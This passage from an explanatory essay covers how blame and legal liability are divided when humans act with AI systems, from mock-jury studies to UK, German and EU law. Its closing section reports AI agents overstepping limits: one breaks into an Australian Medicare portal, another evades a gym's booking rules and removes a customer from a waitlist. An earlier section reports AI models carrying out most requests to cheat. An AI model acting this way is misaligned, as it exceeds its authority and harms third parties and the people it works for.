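An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 American participants. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Score for the main driver | Score for the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
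| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The human's blame score hardly depended on the partner, but the machine's fell from nearly 70 to the mid-50s when a human shared the driving. This pattern benefits the manufacturer more than it harms the driver. When only one driver made a mistake, such as swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would have missed, participants blamed that driver far more, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

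The gap between human and machine varied widely across the five studies. It was about 17 points in each of the first two and 4 points in the third, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The fourth study presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article to 375 people and found a gap of 11 points. The fifth did the same with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 and found a gap of 3 points. Since the best sample produced the smallest gap, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

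Awad and Levine conclude that juries might put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their systems, and that national safety rules may be needed instead. A 3-point gap would hardly sway a jury, but a 17-point gap might. Drivers may also get blame they don't deserve. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people blame drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided, as the idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

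### When the machine or the firm gets more blame

Other experiments suggest that people shift blame away from the human. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 young adults about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. The participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI system separately, from 1 to 7.

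| What the AI system did | What the human did | Human's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Drafted a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the draft | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis | Checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.9 | 4.8 |

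This conflicts with the car and lending studies less than it seems. As the AI system's role grew, the reviewer also lost authority and chances to intervene, and both losses are good reasons to blame someone less. The backup drivers in the car studies kept the full job of intervening, and the lending stories left out who made the final decision. Readers may assume that the human was in charge unless told otherwise.

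Responsibility ratings also depend on which parties participants are asked about. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants could hold a company responsible as well as its AI system and the patients involved. They rated the company most responsible, with an average score of 70, compared with 49 for the AI system and 43 for the patients. The most common scores for the AI system were 0, 50 and 100, so its average describes few participants. Many probably disagreed about whether an AI system can be responsible for anything.

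In some studies that compare a self-driving car with a human driver in similar accidents, people often blame the car more. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes this result alongside the more general finding that people blame artificial agents less than humans. It also suggests that people who can rate only one party may take the chance to blame it, whereas people who rate two will compare them. A machine could therefore be blamed heavily when it drives alone and much less when a human is sitting beside it, as in Awad and Levine's first two studies.

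Having something at stake may reverse the lending result. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who answered questions with ChatGPT's help tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for wrong ones. These students had actually used the AI and made the mistakes, whereas participants in the lending study had nothing to lose by taking the blame at an imaginary bank. Even so, lending participants with an AI partner put 8.5 points less blame on themselves than on someone else in the same position. After a real power cut, the operator might therefore tend to blame the assistant, while colleagues might tend to blame the operator.

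### Getting a machine to cheat

People also behave differently before anything goes wrong if a machine will carry out the act. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. The researchers measured dishonesty, not blame, but they were interested in ways of giving instructions that let people deny having asked for anything dishonest.

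In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The rest delegated the reports to a simple program. About 75% of those who wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", were honest, compared with about 50% of those who chose example data to train the program and about 15% of those who set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

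People who write a rule have to spell out the lie, which they can avoid by setting a dial. Part of the last drop in honesty comes from the scoring. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been scored as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear sign that they asked machines for it more often. But across this task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while four AI models carried out about 60–95%. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to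 current systems. The findings about how people give instructions are less likely to become outdated.

A grid manager who would never tell an operator to ignore a safety margin might still set an AI assistant to "minimise cost" and not ask how it does so. An operator might also refuse to ignore the margin, and the manager would then have to answer the objection. The experiments don't show whether observers would excuse the manager who set the vague goal.

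### Doctors who reject the advice

Mock-jury studies come closest to the night operator's choice, because they vary whether a professional follows an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 American adults read about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

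Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts, while American courts use juries. These are the average ratings after both teams excluded people who failed their checks.

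| AI system's advice | Doctor's response | 1,356 US adults (2020) | 1,202 US adults (2023) | 1,358 German adults (2023) | 248 German doctors (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Gave the high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

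Doctors scored higher for giving the same dose if the AI system had recommended it. In 2020, giving the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI system had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, and the difference was 1.2 points for both the standard and the high dose. In the 2023 American sample, it was only 0.4 points for either dose. The two samples came from different online panels, so the smaller difference may not reflect a change in public opinion.

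Some legal scholars had expected the law to punish doctors who followed unusual AI advice. In these experiments, doctors who rejected such advice gained no clear protection, even though they gave the standard dose.

The effect was also large for radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI system had found it. In *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), mock jurors saw less liability if they learned how often the AI system was wrong. That is reasonable,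 because a warning from a system that often gives false alarms is weaker evidence of a bleed.

The order of work also affects blame, because reading a scan before seeing the AI system's result is evidence of care. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI system's correct warning of a brain bleed. The radiologist read the scan only after the warning in one version, and both before and after it in the other. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the jurors faulted the radiologist who read the scan once and 53% faulted the one who read it twice.

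### The operator's expected blame

These results give a professional who worries about blame a reason to follow the AI assistant. Suppose the professional thinks the assistant's advice has a probability q of being wrong, that rejecting wrong advice is always right, and that either mistake would do equal harm. Suppose also that the radiology figures apply, so the chance of being found at fault is 0.5 after following wrong advice and 0.75 after rejecting correct advice.

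expected blame for following = 0.5 × q

expected blame for rejecting = 0.75 × (1 − q)

Rejecting the advice is better for the customers when q, the probability that the advice is wrong, is above 0.5, but it is safer for the operator only when q is above 0.6. Between those values, an operator who wants to avoid blame will follow advice that is probably wrong. If the operator recorded an independent view first, and this reduced 0.75 to 0.53 as it did for the radiologists, the operator's threshold would fall from 0.6 to about 0.51.

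The calculation is better evidence of the incentive's direction than of its size. Mock jurors read a short account of a case instead of hearing witnesses and arguing with each other, as real jurors do. The radiologists also all missed a real danger, whereas the night operator acted on a false one. Following the machine doesn't always protect people from blame either, since three managers at the Israeli cheese factory held an operator fully responsible for trusting a false alert.

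On a power grid, the incentive could be much stronger, because an overheated line is much easier to notice than a needless power cut. If the company discovered only one needless cut in five, the expected blame for following a wrong recommendation to cut would fall to 0.1 × q. The operator would then expect less blame for rejecting the recommendation only if it had at least an 88% chance of being wrong.

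## Where has the law already assigned responsibility?

Legislators can weaken an operator's incentive to follow bad advice by specifying in advance who is responsible for the machine's part of a decision. They have done this mainly for road vehicles, most thoroughly in Britain and Germany. In the United States, a jury has divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. The European Union has passed broader laws on AI and defective products. Many of these rules had not taken effect by early December 2026.

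### Three roles in British law

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers first judge whether a car can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. A car that needs a human supervisor fails this test, however well it drives. Ministers judge each car for particular places and conditions, so the same car might pass on motorways and fail in towns.

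Every car that passes must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to meet the test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name appears in a public register. If a car can travel with nobody on board who could drive it, a *licensed operator*, also a company, must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

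The third role, the *user-in-charge*, is a person who sits where they could take control of the car but isn't controlling it, because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. Under the Act's chapter on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

The immunity has limits. The user must still be sober and hold a licence, and can't escape a charge by tampering with the car to make the feature work where ministers haven't authorised it. A user also commits an offence by switching the feature on when a careful and competent user would have found it obvious that the car was in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. As with the drunk driver, the law bases fault on an earlier choice that the person had time to think about.

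Under the Act, ministers can order the company to prevent similar mistakes or to compensate road users, and they can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The company isn't convicted of the traffic offence in the user's place. Criminal penalties for companies and their staff are mainly for dishonesty and concealment. Giving ministers false safety information, or withholding information they require, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

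Ministers can also require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for this information. If the company commits the offence, that individual does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The individual must consent to the role, so they can ask for the authority and staff they need before accepting. No rule for grid software creates a comparable role at the supplier.

A self-driving car could therefore kill someone without anybody having committed a crime. Parliament deliberately created this responsibility gap in criminal law. It is narrower than the gap Matthias described, because a named company still has to explain itself to a regulator that can take its cars off the road. Like just culture, the arrangement tolerates honest mistakes and punishes people who hide them, and bereaved families may object to it for the same reasons.

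### The transition demand

When a car and a person share the driving, there has to be a rule for handing control back to the person. Under the Act, the car signals the handover with a *transition demand*, which starts a *transition period*. The user must take control by the end of that period.

| Stage | What the car must do | What the user must do | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is driving | Drive safely and legally | Stay fit to drive and within reach of the controls | Yes |
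| The transition period is running | Keep driving safely and legally | Get ready and take control | Yes |
| The user has taken control | Nothing | Drive | No, except for what the car had already set in motion |
| The period has ended without a response | Alert the user again and deal safely with the situation | Take control | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal with the situation safely |

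Suppose a user takes the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, but too late to avoid a collision. The user is still immune unless their driving in that last moment fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by handing over control of a car that is about to crash.

The rules for cars with this feature must make the transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and must make the demand to take over noticeable to any legal user, including people with disabilities. These requirements match responsibility to ability far better than the last-moment alarm in Uber's Tempe car did. But the Act doesn't specify how many seconds the transition period must last. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) also leaves the safety of handovers out of the draft principles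 for judging cars, and says it will be covered elsewhere in the rules.

The user may have trouble proving what happened. Anyone who claims the immunity must prove that the feature was driving and that the transition period hadn't ended. A user who says that the car failed to cope safely after the period ended need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence will be in the car's data, which may be held by the company with the most to lose from it. Ministers can require companies to share such data with public authorities and insurers, so the detailed rules will matter a great deal to users.

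### No authorised cars yet

Nobody in Britain can use the immunity yet. Ministers can't authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the transport minister Lightwood (2026) said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would put it to Parliament in 2027. A 2018 law makes insurers pay the victims of a self-driving car first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. That law hasn't helped anyone either, because no car is on the official list of vehicles it covers, as the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) point out.

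Ministers have brought other parts of the 2024 Act into force one at a time. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has extended to self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May.

London's first robotaxi service didn't use the scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Uber and the British AI company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars licensed under the ordinary private-hire rules. A licensed driver sits at the wheel, must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, including when the software is driving. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of a driverless permit.

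Britain has one of the world's most carefully divided sets of responsibilities for self-driving cars, but the safety drivers in its self-driving taxis still work under the old rule that the driver is responsible for everything. That may be reasonable for cautious early trials, but it becomes less fair as the software improves and the drivers have less to do.

### Germany's keeper, driver and technical supervisor

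Germany legislated earlier, in 2017 and 2021, and built on its existing traffic law. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the vehicle's *keeper*, usually its owner, is liable for the harm it causes regardless of fault. The keeper is liable even if the automation fails, because such a failure counts as part of the ordinary danger of running a vehicle. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurance without first having to find out whether a person or a computer made the mistake.

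The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, so the driver is liable unless they prove that they took proper care. This makes the rules on looking away important. Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, a legal publisher's text of the Road Traffic Act, sets them out. A person who switches on an approved automated system still counts as the driver, but may turn away from the traffic and the controls as long as they stay alert enough to resume driving. They must take over without delay if the system asks them to. They must also do so if they notice that the conditions for using the system no longer exist, or if this is so obvious that they should have noticed.

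The main difference from the British rules is the duty to notice. In Britain, a user who has received no demand to take over remains immune. The German rule keeps a human safeguard for problems the car fails to detect, such as a storm that its sensors misread. But drivers may look away and must still notice obvious problems, and a court will decide what was obvious after the accident, when most problems seem obvious. Germany partly offsets this by requiring cars to record when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over.

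The permission doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance. According to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, looking away in a car with only assistance functions can still count as negligence.

For cars without a driver, the 2021 law created the *technical supervisor*, a person who watches from outside the car and can switch off the driving system or approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor is liable only if someone proves that they neglected their duties, whereas the law presumes that a driver is at fault. The British licensed operator, by contrast, is a company.

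German law also says the car must not carry out a supervisor's instruction if the manoeuvre would endanger people, and must instead stop in the safest place it can. Grid rules let a power station refuse an operator's order on similar grounds. The German rule is one of the few that apply such grounds to a machine, and it works because the car has a safe default, which is to stop. A control room often has no safe default, since both cutting the power and leaving it on can hurt people.

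| | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim first | The car's insurer, once ministers have listed or authorised the car | The keeper, through compulsory insurance |
| When the person in the car must take over | By the end of the transition period | Without delay when the system asks, or when the need is obvious |
| Who watches a car with no driver | A licensed company | A named person, the technical supervisor |
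| Who answers for the car's driving | The authorised self-driving entity, to the regulator | The keeper, to the victim, and the manufacturer if the car was defective |

According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the chamber that represents the German states recommended in 2017 that manufacturers be strictly liable under traffic law, but the Bundestag didn't adopt the proposal. The Bundestag did double the limits on strict liability for accidents caused by automated driving, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property. An insurer that has paid a victim may then have to argue with the manufacturer about who bears the cost. The parliament's research service considers the relationship between insurer and manufacturer the biggest unsettled question of liability.

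There has been little chance to test these rules. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both won approval for systems that let the driver look away, but announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them because the systems cost too much and few customers wanted them.

### What 33 per cent meant in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts have had to divide responsibility for crashes involving cars that only assist the driver, without special rules for such cars. On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

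McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla went to trial alone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that their lead lawyer also told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed.

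In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Under Florida law, each party at fault generally pays only its own percentage. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's part of the award, and the rest of the division can be calculated from it.

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
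|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| All losses | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla owes all of that sum, which brought its bill to $243 million. Its 33% share of the losses makes up less than a fifth of that total. The percentages alone suggest that the verdict fell mainly on the driver, which is the opposite of the impression given by Tesla's bill.

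The percentages also affected the victims. Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's $86.4 million share, and few private drivers could pay anything close to that. When a court divides fault between a large company and an individual, each percentage point assigned to the individual may therefore reduce what the victims receive.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the region, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. WLF, a legal group that favours business, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

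Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million and Tesla's total bill would fall to roughly $170 million. The $200 million in punitive damages would stay the same if the court multiplies the victims' full losses, because the limit would then be $387 million.

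The jury heard that the driver was plainly careless and still held the designer partly responsible for making that carelessness likely. The verdict is not a guide for other courts on how to divide fault, because juries don't publish their reasoning and another jury could have chosen 20% or 60%. British regulations address the argument about the name more directly. From 7 January 2027, they will restrict certain marketing terms to authorised self-driving vehicles, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains.

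### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than cars. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. High-risk systems include AI safety components in electricity supply, and the table shows how the Act's main duties for such systems apply to the winter power cut.

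| Duty | Who has it | In the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it | Provider | The software firm would have had to consider what an operator could judge in three minutes |
| Explain the system's limits and the data it needs | Provider | The firm would have had to warn that the assistant didn't check for out-of-date limits |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Deployer | The grid company would have had to support the night operator, not just provide a reject button |
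| Make sure that input data under its control suits the system's purpose | Deployer | A database running weeks behind would probably have breached this |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may be dangerous | Deployer | The manager would have had a specific reason to delay or withdraw the assistant |

This fills much of the gap that American grid rules leave about the responsibility of the manager and the firm. The Act also names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. The trial with doctors trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

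The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the "AI Omnibus", took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery will start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A grid company that installs an assistant this winter may therefore run it for years without these duties.

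A supplier might also argue that its assistant isn't high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision and don't materially influence its outcome. The supplier could point to the operator's approval as proof that a human decides. A regulator could test that argument by measuring the operators' causal share. If the share were close to zero, it would be hard to maintain that the assistant has no material influence.

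Authorities will be able to fine companies that break these rules, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The resident in hospital would need to seek it under a different law.

### When software is a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

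Software now counts as a product, which is the most important change for AI. DataGuidance's *EU* quotes the directive's preamble, under which the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that develops a product for its own use, which could include a grid company that builds its own assistant. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

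A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, how other connected products may affect it, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that can still update the product is also liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Contract terms can't limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, so the liability caps common in software contracts would not protect it from the resident's claim.

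The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very hard for someone in hospital who has never seen the software, and the directive helps claimants in several ways.

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
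2. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or malfunctions obviously in ordinary use.
3. If a defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

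The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules could trigger the presumption about mandatory safety rules, but the high-risk rules have been delayed, so claimants will have little use for it before December 2027.

Manufacturers can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, though EU countries may exclude this defence. A developer might use it when a learning system behaves unpredictably, in a way that no test could have revealed. It wouldn't help the firm that built the grid assistant, because any engineer could have asked what happens when a line limit is out of date.

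Under the directive, unlike Florida law, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't fall because a third party was also at fault. If the Key Largo crash had happened under these rules, and a court had found the car defective and valued the harm the same way, the victims could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver under national law. The manufacturer therefore bears the risk that the driver can't pay, which falls on victims in Florida. This is better for victims, but a company that was a third at fault may end up paying all the damages.

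### The liability law that the EU withdrew

The directive helps people sue manufacturers, but not a deployer that bought a system that wasn't defective and used it badly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have helped people sue such a deployer.

Under that proposal, a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. It could also have presumed that a company's carelessness led to the AI system's harmful output, if the link was reasonably likely and the claimant had proved the carelessness. A deployer would have been careless, for example, if it fed a high-risk system data unsuited to its purpose. The grid company's old database seems to fit that description well.

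Even so, the proposal would probably not have helped the resident. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the decision, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to the human in the usual way. The night operator's click would have put the case outside the special rules. The Commission's reasoning works when the advice has little influence, but the Commission did not account for people accepting nearly everything an assistant recommends.

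### The power cut under these laws

Suppose the winter power cut happened in an EU country after all of these laws had taken effect. The resident could seek compensation for the injury from the software firm, arguing that the grid assistant was defective because it didn't check for out-of-date limits. The firm would reply that its software worked correctly and the customer's data was wrong. The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, so the outdated limit in the database isn't itself a defective product. The resident's better argument is that stale data is a foreseeable condition of use, which a safe assistant should be able to detect.

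A bakery that lost a night's production would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work. The bakery and the resident could sue the grid company under national law, which varies and may limit what power companies owe. Electricity also counts as a product, but it is doubtful that an outage amounts to supplying a defective product.

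None of these laws protects the operator as Britain would protect a user-in-charge. The AI Act places its duties on the company and leaves the operator's position to national employment and criminal law, so a prosecutor could still charge the person who accepted the recommendation. None of the laws sets a minimum time for considering advice or requires an assistant to signal that it has left the conditions in which it works reliably. An operator can comply with all of them and still have only three minutes to judge a number that looks right.

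The directive doesn't cover nuclear accidents that fall under international conventions. These older conventions generally make the plant's operating company liable for all the damage, whoever caused it, so the supplier of a faulty AI adviser would usually owe the victims nothing. Victims don't have to argue about who caused the accident, but suppliers have one less reason to be careful, unless the operator writes one into its contracts with them.

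American control rooms are subject to less law of this kind. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but it doesn't specify which company or employee is responsible.

### Why roads came first

Roads already had systems for licensing, insurance and crash investigation, which helps explain why the law has assigned responsibility there, but the new statutes suggest another reason. Traffic law assumed that every vehicle had a driver, so companies couldn't sell driverless cars until legislators changed it. In its 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government noted that the EU's vehicle-approval rules also always presupposed a person driving. Carmakers therefore had to ask for new laws, and legislators could attach duties to the permissions they granted.

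Neither the supplier of a control-room assistant nor the grid company using it needs such permission from a legislator. The assistant fits within the existing rules as long as a certified operator clicks "accept". Because the operator's presence makes the system lawful, legislators aren't prompted to decide who else should be responsible.

Roads also have a standard that most people understand. British courts already judged human drivers against a "careful and competent" driver, and the 2024 Act applies that standard to self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport reports that 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation supported it and 39% didn't, some because they wanted a higher standard. There is also plenty of data for comparing machines with people. The department cites a study by the robotaxi company Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85%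 fewer crashes with serious injuries than among human drivers.

No comparable figure exists for grid assistants. Storms that force an operator to consider cutting off a district are rare, each one is different, and nobody can easily tell afterwards whether another operator would have done better. A legislator who wanted to require an assistant to be as safe as a careful and competent grid operator would first have to find out how often such operators are wrong.

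## What changes when AI agents act with no one watching?

A grid assistant works with an operator who clicks "accept", so an inquiry can question at least one person. An *AI agent* takes many steps in software towards a goal, often with no operator to approve them. A person or company gives it a task, and it searches, logs in to websites, fills in forms and writes code until it finishes or stops without finishing. Whoever set the task may see only the result.

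Most liability rules assume that one company developed the system, one deployed it and one user directed it. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that agents already no longer fit this model. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent reviews its suppliers by requesting a score for each one from a credit firm's rating agent. The rating agent uses a data company's search agent to check court records. The search agent wrongly matches a small toolmaker with a bankrupt company of the same name. The rating agent gives the toolmaker a low score because of the match, the purchasing agent cancels its contract overnight, and the toolmaker has to lay off staff.

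Nobody at the manufacturer chose the data company, and perhaps nobody there knew it was involved. The purchasing agent picked the rating agent while working, and the rating agent picked the search agent. Product law has rules for companies that assemble goods from other firms' components, but Srinivasan points out that those rules presuppose that the components are fixed in advance. In this case, software chose the components as it worked. There was also no human buyer who might have found it odd that a reliable supplier had gone bankrupt without anyone hearing about it.

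Real chains may be much longer. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that one agent might divide a task among thousands of subagents, leaving no human able to easily reconstruct what they did. The best-known incidents of 2026 each involved a single agent, and people still argued about who was responsible.

### The Medicare portal

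In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

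| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness |
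| 19 September | The prime minister's office had been told |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, and the news reached the head of government nine days later. The medical data accessed in the breach were aggregated statistics, not patients' records, as the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). According to OpenAI's email to the agency, parts of the portal's internal program files and settings were also read.

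The agent was running on an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but conceded that it should have told the agency much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

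### The fitness class

The other case is much smaller and less certain. An Australian whom reporters call Andrew asked an AI assistant to book morning classes at a gym. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that connects an AI model to a user's accounts and other tools. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the assistant got around the gym's limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It removed the customer at the top of the list and told Andrew that he had moved from fourth place to third. Andrew asked it to put the customer back, but it couldn't.

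Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted the story. But Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, took it seriously enough to publish advice (ASD, 2026). The agency noted that the agent had done what the user asked in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved, and recommended that people review and approve what their agents do.

| | Medicare portal | Fitness class |
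|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | OpenAI, during its own training and evaluation | Andrew |
| Who could have stopped it? | OpenAI, with tighter limits on the agent, and Services Australia, with better security | Andrew, by requiring approval of each step, the model's developer, and the booking software's provider |
| Who knew? | Apparently nobody at the time, then OpenAI by August | Andrew, as soon as the agent reported back |
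| Who answered for it? | OpenAI, with an apology and testimony | Andrew, in part, by having the agent warn the software provider |

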